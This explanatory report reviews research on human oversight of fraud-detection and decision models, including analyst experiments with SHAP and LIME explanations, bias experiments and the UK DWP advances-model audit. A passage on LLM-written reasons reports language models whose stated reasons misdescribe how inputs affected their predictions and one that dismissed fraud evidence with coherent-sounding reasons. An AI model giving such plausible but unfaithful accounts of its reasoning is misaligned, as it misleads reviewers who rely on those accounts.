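| With SHAP | 67.3 | 3.2% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 65.6 | 2.8% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 57.7 | 2.6% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% |
| With random explanations | 56.3 | 1.2% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant explanations | 62.2 | 1.6% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

Of 1,000 reviewed payments, 150 are fraudulent and 850 are honest. With the score, analysts catch 74 of the frauds (49 per cent) and miss 76. They also refuse 102 of the honest payments (12 per cent), so 58 per cent of the payments they refuse are honest. Without the score, they catch about as many frauds but refuse 159 honest payments.

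If every payment had the same value, the mistakes made with the score would cost the equivalent of 310 payments (76 × 3 + 102 × 0.8), against 450 if the merchant approved everything. The analysts are therefore worth having at these costs, even though they miss half the fraud that reaches them. With the score, the measured cost fell from 9.5 to 8.9 per cent of revenue, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The score mainly reduced refusals of honest customers, which count for little in this measure.

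Most of the 28 seconds saved per payment came from analysts' greater willingness to decide alone. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes to the decision time for every escalated payment, so the 3.7-percentage-point fall in escalations accounts for about 22 of those seconds. The analysts' own reading time fell by only about six seconds per payment.

### More confidence, but no better decisions

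Explanations slowed the analysts by 6 seconds with LIME and 16 with SHAP, and did not significantly change the revenue lost, but the analysts were more confident with them. They gave their decisions the highest confidence rating 12 per cent of the time with the data alone, 24 per cent with the score, 27 per cent with SHAP explanations, 33 per cent with TreeInterpreter and 36 per cent with LIME. Losses were also highest with LIME, although the difference could be chance.

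Analysts did as well with random explanations as with real ones. They could tell that something was wrong with the random explanations, because they rated the information as much poorer and were less confident than with the real ones. But their decisions hardly differed. This suggests that the analysts were not using the content of the real explanations to separate fraud from honest payments.

The lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence that explanations had no effect, because each arm had only about 75 frauds. With so few, a measured recall of 49 per cent is compatible with a true recall between about 38 and 61 per cent. Recall was lower in all five arms with explanations, real or fake, than with the score alone. The experiment cannot rule out that an extra panel on the screen made analysts miss more fraud.

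In interviews afterwards, the three analysts described using the explanations differently. One treated them as pointers to parts of the data. Another stopped reading them when they did not make sense and worked faster as a result. The third checked every listed value against the record. The analysts asked for information the explanations lacked, such as how accurate similar explanations had been and whether the reasons matched their team's usual practice.

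The explanations most likely failed because they told the analysts nothing new. In the case of the woman in Lisbon, a list might include the mismatch between the delivery and billing addresses, but the analyst can already see both, and the list cannot include the holiday that explains the mismatch. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses experiments outside finance and reaches a similar conclusion. Explanations helped people detect deception but did little to help them judge whether a review was positive, because in that task they added hardly any information that people lacked.

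### Why the two experiments disagree

The score made analysts less accurate in the 2021 experiment but raised their accuracy from 76.6 to 82.2 per cent in the 2022 experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues think the share of fraud explains much of this difference. Analysts used to a review band with 15 per cent fraud will approve most payments, and in 2021 they approved about 77 per cent of those they saw with a score, although half were fraudulent.

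If the recall and false positive rates from 2021 had applied to a band with 15 per cent fraud, accuracy would have been 77 per cent with the data alone, almost the same as in 2022. It would have been between 78 and 81 per cent with explanations, within three points of the 2022 results, and 72 per cent with the score alone, ten points lower than in 2022. The artificial sample therefore accounts for most of the gap between the studies, but not for the loss of accuracy that the score appeared to cause.

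That damage was measured on 200 payments, so chance may explain part of it. The analysts could not escalate cases in 2021 either, so they had to guess on ones they would normally have escalated. By the repeat, they also had more experience with this kind of experiment. Nobody has determined how much each of these factors contributed.

Although their headline results differ, both studies found that the score made analysts faster, and neither found that explanations significantly improved decisions compared with the score alone.

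Both experiments have the same weaknesses. Three analysts from one merchant took part, so one analyst's habits could affect every figure, although the later study adjusted for differences between the three when checking its results. The analysts worked through the stages in the same order, starting with the data alone, so some of the speed credited to the score may come from practice. The random explanations came near the end, and may look good because the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then. Neither experiment gave the analysts the feedback on mistakes that they would get in their normal work, which might have taught them when to trust an explanation. The experiments also didn't test the model deciding alone, so the results don't show whether a well-chosen threshold inside the band would have beaten the analysts.

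### A larger test in 2026

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether a better version of Shapley values would change the result. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. Participants judged cases from five data sets covering card fraud, credit, home loans, income and health in pregnancy. They saw a score with either no explanation or an explanation from one of the eight versions, always in the same layout, and rated how clear the explanation was and how confident they felt.

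None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy. For someone who would be right 80 per cent of the time without an explanation, the estimated accuracy with one ranged from about 75 to 83 per cent. Three versions increased the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. An error in the model's score was by far the strongest predictor of a wrong decision.

The versions did differ in clarity. The clearest, according to participants, was the one that treats all inputs as independent. They rated the most concise version, which concentrates the score on a few inputs, as confusing, although designers often assume shorter lists are easier to use. The technical measures researchers normally use to rank explanations did not predict which ones people found clear.

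Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias in this combination of more confidence without more accuracy. The worry is reasonable, but confidence is only a warning sign. Direct evidence of automation bias would be people accepting more of the model's wrong scores when they see an explanation. In the 2022 experiment, the analysts' extra confidence did not lead them to escalate less. The new study covers far more people and cases than the earlier two, but only five of its participants check fraud for a living, so it is weaker evidence about professionals than its size suggests.

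### Reasons written by language models

Some firms are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values, rules and case records into written explanations for staff. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* warns that these explanations can be plausible without reflecting how the fraud model reached its result. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) documents a related problem in language models that do the classifying themselves. In some financial tasks, their stated reasons described an input as raising the prediction when measurement showed that it lowered it.

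Most published tests rate the text itself. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), evaluators scored written accounts of 20 confirmed money-mule alerts without knowing which model had written each one (a money mule is someone whose account passes on stolen money). One model averaged 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness, so its accounts were mostly true but left out things an analyst would expect to see. For *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six money-laundering investigators rated draft reports as 70 per cent complete and judged that the drafts would save 61 per cent of their time. These ratings are opinions about documents, and the analysts in 2022 gave the same kind of opinions about explanations that did not help them.

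Evidence about decisions is scarce. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) examined 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found evidence from people or users in three. None cleanly reported the time or money spent on each decision. Gabani classified the sources alone and stopped collecting them in May 2026. Later or unpublished trials could change these findings.

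Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, compared a language model's verdicts with the fraud score it was supposed to improve on, using 60 simulated mobile-money payments with middling scores, half of them fraudulent. The model could look up the payment, its fraud score with the main SHAP values, the accounts involved and similar past cases before giving a verdict with written reasons. It got 39 cases right, compared with 43 for the simple rule of treating every score of 0.5 or more as fraud.

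The two methods disagreed on eight cases. In two the language model corrected the score, and in six it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. If both outcomes were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance nearly three times in ten, so the test does not prove that the language model made things worse. But in all eight cases the score pointed to fraud and the language model cleared the payment because it closely resembled an honest one from the past. One of these payments was a large, fraudulent cash withdrawal through an account that had received money from nine different senders. In its written reasons, the language model mentioned the nine senders and the high score but dismissed both.

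The written reasons were coherent for both right and wrong decisions, so an analyst could not have used their quality to decide which decisions to trust. The language model could also have passed cases to a person but never did. Sharma used Llama 3.3 70B, which is old by 2026 standards, and a newer model might do better. Shuster, Zloof and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful, suggesting in *FIA Framework* that language models may be especially useful for ambiguous alerts, on which Sharma's model did poorly.

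Better writing alone may not solve the problem. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, used language models to turn SHAP values into highly rated prose about forecasts of a household's electricity use. The prose did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and it made unreliable forecasts harder to spot. It did raise confidence, but so did filler text. The readers were also language models, so the result is only weak evidence about people, though it resembles what happened with the fake explanations in 2022.

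*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) ("AML" is anti-money-laundering) makes a more promising proposal, which is to attach the supporting records to each recommendation so that an investigator can check them. This would make false statements easy to catch, but it would not have caught the error over the nine senders, which was a wrong judgement about correct facts.

### The case for models people can read directly

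All these methods add an explanation to a model that nobody can read. The alternative is to use a simpler model. The two-input model at the start of this section needs no Shapley values, because its table of four scores is the whole model. It can also be written as a scorecard, in hundredths, that starts at 2 and adds 8 for a new device, 4 for a foreign payee, and 16 more if both apply. When the analyst learns that the customer has bought a new phone, she removes the 8 and the 16 and gets 6, the correct score, whereas with the Shapley values she got 14.

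In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against relying on explanations of black-box models in high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it, while any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the reader cannot tell which. She also argued that readable models need not be less accurate when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised inputs, as fraud data often do.

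Readable models also make system oversight easier. A manager can look at each line of a scorecard, ask why it is there and remove it if necessary. She would still need error rates for each group of customers, because a readable model can be biased.

Jesus and colleagues, by contrast, write that simpler models generally predict much less accurately than complex ones, and that only a few fields, such as credit scoring, treat complexity as a real obstacle. Their experiment did not test the difference in accuracy, because they had no permission to change the merchant's model. A scorecard also has to leave out most of the available information to stay readable. With 111 inputs there are 6,105 possible pairs, and fraud may be detectable only from an unusual combination.

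The importance of a small loss of accuracy depends on the number of cases. Suppose a readable model catches 78 per cent of fraud and a complex one catches 80 per cent, with equal false positives. The readable model would miss about 14 more frauds in the first section's example of a million online payments, worth roughly €1,000 at the average of €76 each. For a firm with ten million such payments a day, that is about €3.8 million a year. A benefit agency that handles 20,000 claims a year, 2 per cent of them fraudulent, would miss eight more frauds. In return, its staff could tell every claimant exactly which facts counted against them. The case for readable models is much stronger for benefits and loans than for card payments.

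It is less clear that readable models would improve case review. In 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which people predicted flat prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output than those who could not, but worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Amarasinghe and colleagues left readable models to future work, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues showed SHAP values even for their simpler models.

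## Experiments with reviewers given biased recommendations

The fraud analysts in those experiments worked with a model whose biases nobody had measured. To test whether reviewers correct a biased model, researchers need to know its bias in advance. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, built such a model. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources, to choose between applicants for a loan or a job. About a third worked alone, another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both.

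### Borrowers who could keep the money

Many experiments of this kind use fictional applicants, so no choice is right or wrong. Gaudeul and colleagues instead recruited 528 members of the public as applicants in February 2023 and used a trust game to measure how well each would repay a loan. A lender gives the borrower 100 points, worth €4.30, which a project turns into 300, and the borrower decides how many to send back, from none to all. Borrowers returned 108 points on average. For the hiring half of the experiment, the same people added up sets of four small numbers for five minutes and got 61 sums right on average.

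The researchers then trained four random forests, a generic and a "fair" model each for lending and hiring, to predict which applicants would come in the top 30 per cent. All four used age, education, income and an interview score from a short questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The generic models also used gender and nationality. For the fair models, the researchers first tried reweighting the training data but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once, so they left out both inputs. "Fair" therefore means only that the model did not use these two characteristics, and income could still act as a proxy for either. In lending, the generic model was right in 91.7 per cent of cases and the fair one in 84.5 per cent, against 70 per cent for a model that always predicted that an applicant would fall outside the top 30 per cent.

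In the summer of 2023, the professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. They saw six characteristics per applicant. Participants who were given a model also saw its grade for each characteristic (calculated with LIME) and an overall grade, on a five-step scale from double minus to double plus. The researchers told participants whether relying on the model could lead them to discriminate, and that they were free to ignore it. A lender's bonus was the amount that one of the chosen borrowers had repaid. A recruiter earned four points for each sum that one of the people hired had solved correctly, minus a wage of 100 points. Reviewers therefore earned most by picking the best applicant, regardless of gender or nationality.

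### Little use of the advice, but a shift towards its bias

Reviewers who worked alone did no better than they would have done by picking at random, and the models did not help them.

| Average result of the applicants chosen | No model | Fair model | Generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid to lenders | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid, had lenders always followed the model | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
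| Correct sums, for recruiters | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Correct sums, had recruiters always followed the model | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Always following the generic model would have earned a lender ten more points, worth 43 cents, which may not have been enough to make people think hard about the grades. The comparison may also make the models look better than they are, because the reviewers were choosing among the same 528 people who had supplied the training data.

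When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, reviewers chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Someone who followed the model in one case out of ten and tossed a coin in the other nine would choose that applicant equally often. Gaudeul and colleagues had predicted that reviewers would follow the fair model more often than the discriminatory one, but reviewers did not. Telling reviewers which model they had seems to have had no effect, and they rated the two models as equally fair.

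The generic model's bias still affected reviewers' choices. Without a model, and with other characteristics held equal, reviewers chose a woman over a man about 54 per cent of the time. This preference disappeared with the fair model. With the generic model, which graded men higher, reviewers preferred men, mainly because male reviewers changed their choices. Reviewers with the generic model also chose Italians less often. The report is inconsistent about whose choices on nationality changed more, naming Italian reviewers in one passage and German reviewers in another.

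Before making any choices, 51 per cent of reviewers said they favoured men, 60 per cent said they favoured Germans, and only 17 per cent called gender irrelevant. These stated preferences predicted their choices about equally strongly whether they had the fair model, the generic model or no model. Reviewers also chose applicants of their own nationality more often than their stated preferences implied. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the bias was partly conscious and partly unconscious. This distinction matters for the remedy, because the European Commission's page on the project says that deliberate misuse might call for restrictions and honest mistakes for softer help.

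The economist T. A. Khan had shown that an unbiased model can make discrimination worse by helping a prejudiced recruiter compare candidates more accurately. Suppose a woman would do work worth 7 and a man work worth 6, and the recruiter picks the man unless the woman is at least 2 better. With an accurate model, the recruiter sees the true gap of 1 and hires the man. Without one, the recruiter might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign of this effect, but their reviewers barely used the grades, so they could hardly have used them to discriminate more precisely.

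*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a shorter conference paper on the experiment, describes the main result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, and not as automation bias. This fits the finding that reviewers earned less by overriding the models. The result is less reassuring about discrimination, because reviewers who generally resisted the advice still moved in the direction of its bias. The EDPS considers human oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by promoting fairness. The reviewers who had the generic model did not meet that standard.

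The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants, who said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The interviewees were volunteers, so their views may not be typical, but their answers suggest why a reviewer might accept a biased recommendation that suits the firm.

### People follow advice that suits them

Gaudeul and colleagues cite experiments published in 2023 by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc on what they call selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and ignoring it otherwise. In the first experiment, members of the public judged a teacher after seeing a prediction of the teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, while others believed it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the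 algorithm any more than the expert, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias. Their test is narrower than the definition used so far, because it would not detect people who accept every kind of advice too readily.

A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and it again made no difference whether the advice came from a machine or a person. This pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over public authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, vigilance depends on recent news and may fade.

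Professionals can also accept advice selectively, based on their own judgement. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers who do this will catch some of a system's mistakes, but they will also reject correct advice when their intuition is wrong. Ge and colleagues assumed this behaviour in their theory of selective compliance.

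### Sixteen rounds of bad advice

Reviewers in the JRC experiment did not learn during the task whether they had chosen well, and several complained about it afterwards. Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025), in *Advised by an Algorithm*, tested whether information would help people deal with poor advice. They paid 1,565 American online workers to estimate the number of dots in each of 16 images. Each image had 942 to 3,084 dots, too many to count in the minute allowed. For each image, the worker made a guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and could then revise the guess.

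The algorithm counted the dots in three patches near the edge of the image and scaled the result up to the whole. The dots were denser in the middle, so its estimates were consistently too low. A fraud model could fail in a similar way if it were trained on one kind of customer and used on another.

The main comparison included 1,263 of the workers. Some saw how the algorithm sampled the image, some learned the right answer after each round, some got both kinds of help, and some got neither.

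| Help given | Followed the advice, compared with no help | Accuracy, compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Less | No better, possibly worse |
| Right answer after each round | Less, by the smallest margin | Better |
| Both | Less, by the largest margin | About the same |

The explanation let people recognise that the advice was poor but gave them nothing better to replace it with. Although the algorithm's estimate was biased, it was closer to the truth than the guesses of participants without help in 14 of the 16 rounds, so rejecting it was often a mistake. A 2022 version of the paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good*, reported that explanation made decisions worse. The 2025 version reports only that it did not improve them, because the harm shrank sharply once the researchers excluded implausibly low guesses.

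People may have improved with feedback without learning to judge the algorithm. Someone who has just seen that an image held 2,000 dots has a useful starting point for the next image, with or without advice. Biermann and colleagues acknowledge this. Fraud analysts would gain less from such a starting point, because knowing that the last payment was honest does little to help them judge the next one.

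Another 302 workers received both kinds of help, but the dots were evenly spread in every second image, which made the algorithm accurate on those images. Workers followed it more closely in the rounds where it was accurate, and its accuracy in those rounds did not make them trust it more in the others. People can apparently learn where a model fails, at least when they can see the conditions that cause the failure and get the right answer within seconds.

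A Parliament Magazine article about the experiment repeats Walter's call for compulsory tests of human oversight. It adds that nobody should introduce a system in its current form if reviewers cannot prevent its biases, a position close to Green's.

### A person and a model together, compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

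| Combination compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of person and AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks only | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

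On average, people did better with an AI system than without one, but not as well as whichever of the two was better alone. In one set of experiments, when the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. But when the task was classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. Explanations and statements of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

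The JRC lenders fit the unfavourable half of the pattern, and so do the American judges in a study that Walter cites. According to that study, courts would have imprisoned considerably fewer people, with no loss of public safety, if the judges had followed their risk scores. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova report an online experiment with 292 people, some of whom could alter a recommendation. The paper's full title describes the effect of human involvement as "increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy". If people accept a system more readily because they can change its results, a firm that adds reviewers to gain acceptance may end up with more errors.

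Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the earlier analysis for generative AI only. They used AI agents to find papers and extract the figures, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The gain over people alone was 0.53. The loss against the better of person and AI was 0.35, though only 171 results allowed that comparison. In an exploratory finding that differs from 2024, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. The update also excludes simple predictive models, so it is better evidence about language models that draft case reports than about ordinary fraud scores.

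### What carries over to fraud review

The rate at which reviewers follow advice in experiments does not carry over to fraud alerts. In the JRC experiment, overriding a recommendation usually meant passing over the better bet. In a queue of 1,000 alerts of which 5 per cent are true, overriding is right 950 times. With the online merchant's costs, refusing all 1,000 payments would cost the equivalent of 760 payments (950 × 0.8), while approving them all would cost 150 (50 × 3). It is therefore sensible for an analyst to override most alerts, and only her decisions on the 50 frauds can show whether she overrides too many.

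Small differences in treatment probably carry over, and they matter more when most cases are false alarms. If analysts receive 1,000 false alerts from each of two groups and clear 90 per cent in one and 85 per cent in the other, 100 honest customers in the first group lose their payments and 150 in the second. That is 50 per cent more, from a gap of five percentage points, which is about the size of the JRC reviewers' preferences.

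The meta-analyses don't show whether fraud analysts help, because that depends on whether the analysts or the model would do better alone. Reviewers in the JRC and dot experiments could not phone a customer or gather other new information, so those results apply most directly to analysts who decide only by rereading a file.

Reviewers' own reports are also poor evidence of how much they rely on a model. In the JRC experiment, people who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it than people who said they had not. A bank may therefore learn little by asking its analysts whether they depend too heavily on the fraud score.

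### Ways of improving review

Researchers have tested making reviewers decide before they see the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment with about 200 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared simple explanations with three designs that forced people to think first, including this one. The forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong suggestions, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Biermann and colleagues made everyone guess first, so their experiment could not measure the benefit of doing so. Most of their participants who had no further help still could not tell how good the advice was. Deciding first would also use up some of the time that a fraud score saves analysts.

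Giving the person and the AI separate parts of the task may help more. In nearly all the decision experiments in the 2024 analysis, each made the whole decision and the person's was final. Only three experiments divided the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. By 2026 there was stronger evidence, which associated division of labour with better results than people achieved alone, and better results than either the person or the AI achieved alone, whichever was better. A bank could let the model rank the alerts and ask analysts only for information the model lacks, such as whether the customer recognises the payment.

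Feedback worked in the dot experiment, but a fraud team gets distorted feedback. Francis de Véricourt and colleagues studied this problem in *Is Your Machine Better Than You? You May Never Know*, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust*. In one of their examples, a doctor decides whether to perform a biopsy. If she decides against it, she may never learn whether the machine was right. Her trust in the machine then stays the same, according to Workplace Insight's *Even when machines make better decisions than humans, people still override them*.

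Fraud analysts don't see the outcomes of refused payments, so nearly every mistake they hear about is a payment they should have refused. This feedback would teach them to refuse more people. Balanced feedback requires a control group, or planted test cases whose answers the firm already knows.

Test cases also address the rarity of fraud. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures, as a baggage screener does. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when one picture in 100 did. In later experiments, short practice sessions with many objects and full feedback helped volunteers keep up their performance when objects became rare again. These were laboratory tasks with pictures, so a bank would have to check whether the method works on payment records.

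The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the JRC study, proposes clear rules on when to override a model, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data for reviewers on their own performance and possible biases. The experiment tested none of these. Planted cases could supply the data on bias, but a firm would need about 680 honest ones per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that analysts clear 90 per cent of honest customers in one group and 85 per cent in another. Reviewing them would take some 30 hours in total at 79 seconds each, which is feasible for a whole team but hardly for each analyst.

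## Audits of fraud models in use

Unlike the researchers in those experiments, who knew how biased their models were, an auditor of a live system has to work out both the model's bias and the reviewers' effect from case records. Auditors usually count how many people in each group the model flagged, how many of them staff investigated, and how many turned out to have committed fraud. Most published audits of this kind concern welfare benefits, because journalists, campaigners and parliamentary committees can press public agencies to release their figures.

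### Comparing flags with confirmed fraud

Suppose a benefit agency receives 10,000 claims from each of three groups, and staff investigate every claim that the model flags.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and investigated | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Confirmed as fraud | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged but cleared | 160 | 320 | 360 |
| Share of flags confirmed | 20% | 20% | 10% |

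The model flags B twice as often as A, but investigators also confirm twice as much fraud in B, so a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. The model also flags C twice as often as A, but investigators find no more fraud in C despite 200 extra investigations. Under this comparison, which economists call an outcome test, the higher flag rate is justified for B but not for C. The justified gap still burdens honest people in B, 320 of whom are investigated, compared with 160 in A.

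The outcome test leaves out fraud among people the model did not flag. Suppose the agency also checks 1,000 unflagged claims at random in A and in B, and finds 10 frauds in each sample. That implies about 98 missed frauds in A and 96 in B, which brings the totals to about 138 and 176. B has only about 1.3 times as much fraud as A, yet the model flags it twice as often. The model catches 45 per cent of the fraud in B and 29 per cent in A. Much of the gap in flags therefore comes from more thorough checking of B, although the outcome test made the gap look fully justified. These estimates would be rough, because each sample contains only 10 frauds.

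Totals can also make an even-handed rule look biased. Suppose an agency investigates everyone whose chance of fraud is above 20 per cent. In one group, half the flagged claims are crude forgeries with a 90 per cent chance of fraud and the rest have a 25 per cent chance, so staff confirm about 58 per cent of flags. In another group, every flagged claim has a 25 per cent chance, so staff confirm only 25 per cent. The second group's lower rate can look like bias against it, even though the agency applied the same threshold to both. An auditor can avoid this error by comparing only people who scored near the threshold, but that requires individual records.

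A fraud is usually "confirmed" when a member of staff decides against the claimant. If investigators are quicker to disbelieve one group, they refuse more of its claims, which makes the model's flags on that group look correct.

In the same counts, the model flags C at twice the rate of A, but staff confirm fraud at the same rate in both groups, so review removes the gap from the final decisions. B's rate is twice A's at both stages, so review leaves that gap in place.

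### The UK model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first regular payment. In 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, estimated that fraudsters had made about 100,000 claims for advances in 18 months. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) responded with several controls, including a machine-learning model that scores requests for advances. The DWP has used the model since May 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. A member of staff decides every request that the model rates as high-risk.

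DWP was slow to publish its tests for bias. Its annual report said that a fairness analysis had raised no immediate concerns but left out the results, as the Public Law Project, a legal charity, complained in *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The charity then used freedom-of-information rules to obtain an 11-page analysis from February 2024. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis showed statistically significant gaps by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model flagged and in what staff then decided. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its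 automated systems says committee*.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests scored between April 2024 and March 2025. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that the model scores almost a million requests a year. For each group, DWP calculated how often the model flagged a request and how often staff refused a flagged one, then divided each rate by the comparison group's. The last column below is the product of these two ratios. It is the share of all the group's requests that the model flagged and staff then refused, divided by the same share for the comparison group.

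| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Flags upheld by staff | Flagged and refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
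| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Staff review narrowed the gap for people over 45, left it almost unchanged for foreign nationals and widened it for people under 35. The widening may be legitimate, since staff may have found more fraud in that group. The figure for people over 65 is the least reliable, because they made up only 0.1 per cent of the data, or roughly 1,000 people.

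Even with staff review, older people were checked more often. The model flagged those aged 55 to 65 at 2.8 times the rate of the comparison group, and a smaller share of those flags proved correct. It must therefore have flagged older people whom staff then cleared at more than 2.8 times the comparison group's rate. DWP reports a median delay of only one day for people whom the model flagged and staff approved, while requests that no fraud control picked out were typically paid the same day. The median gives little information about the longest delays, which matter because advances are for people who have nothing else to live on while they wait.

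#### A weak definition of a good result

DWP treats a result as good if the two ratios are consistent, which in practice means both are above 1 or both are below it. Couples pass because the model flags them slightly less often than single people and staff are only a quarter as likely to uphold those flags. But on an outcome test, that low rate of upheld flags is about as bad as the result for people over 65. Foreign nationals fail DWP's rule, even though staff upheld flags on them about as often as flags on UK nationals, which is what an outcome test requires.

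The department also calls a ratio "notable" only if it falls outside the range 0.80 to 1.25. For people aged 25 to 34, the flagging ratio (1.13) and the upholding ratio (1.22) are both within that range, but multiplying them gives a refusal ratio of 1.38, which is outside it.

These results don't rule out bias by nationality. The outcome test relies on staff being right about whom they refuse, and on knowing how much fraud the model misses in each group. DWP already collects some of the data needed to check this. It sends staff a random sample of requests that the model rated low-risk, mixed with the high-risk ones, without telling them the rating or that a model made the referral. This protects against automation bias better than anything in the experiments described earlier, where reviewers saw the model's grades. The sample could also be used to estimate missed fraud in each group, but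 the published audit uses it only to show that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as often as random selection.

That figure implies that most flagged people are honest. DWP estimated losses from fraud and error on advances at between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, out of £0.8 billion paid, or at most about 7.5 per cent. Even if the share of fraudulent requests was as high as that, only about 22 per cent of flagged requests were fraudulent, so staff would have cleared three or four people for each one they refused.

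The audit could not test for bias by ethnicity or sex. Universal Credit claimants can skip the equality questions, and fewer than 70 per cent of those the model flagged had answered them, so DWP did not use the answers. Amnesty International argues that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP also points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a fraudulent claim that gives the claimant's age as 60 may not come from someone of that age. That is a fair reason not to treat the figures as evidence about older people's honesty, but it does not help an honest 60-year-old whose real circumstances resemble those that fraudsters invent.

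#### What the department did next

DWP concluded that concerns about discrimination were minimal and that it was reasonable to keep using the model, but decided to retrain it to reduce the gaps by age and nationality. The model learns from the outcomes of past requests, according to DWP's official transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*. Any wrongful refusals may therefore be used as examples of fraud to train the next version.

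The retraining was still pending in April 2026, when Trendall reported that DWP would describe the changes in an assessment of the model's effectiveness. DWP sent the committee an assessment in July with its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), and the committee published it in September.

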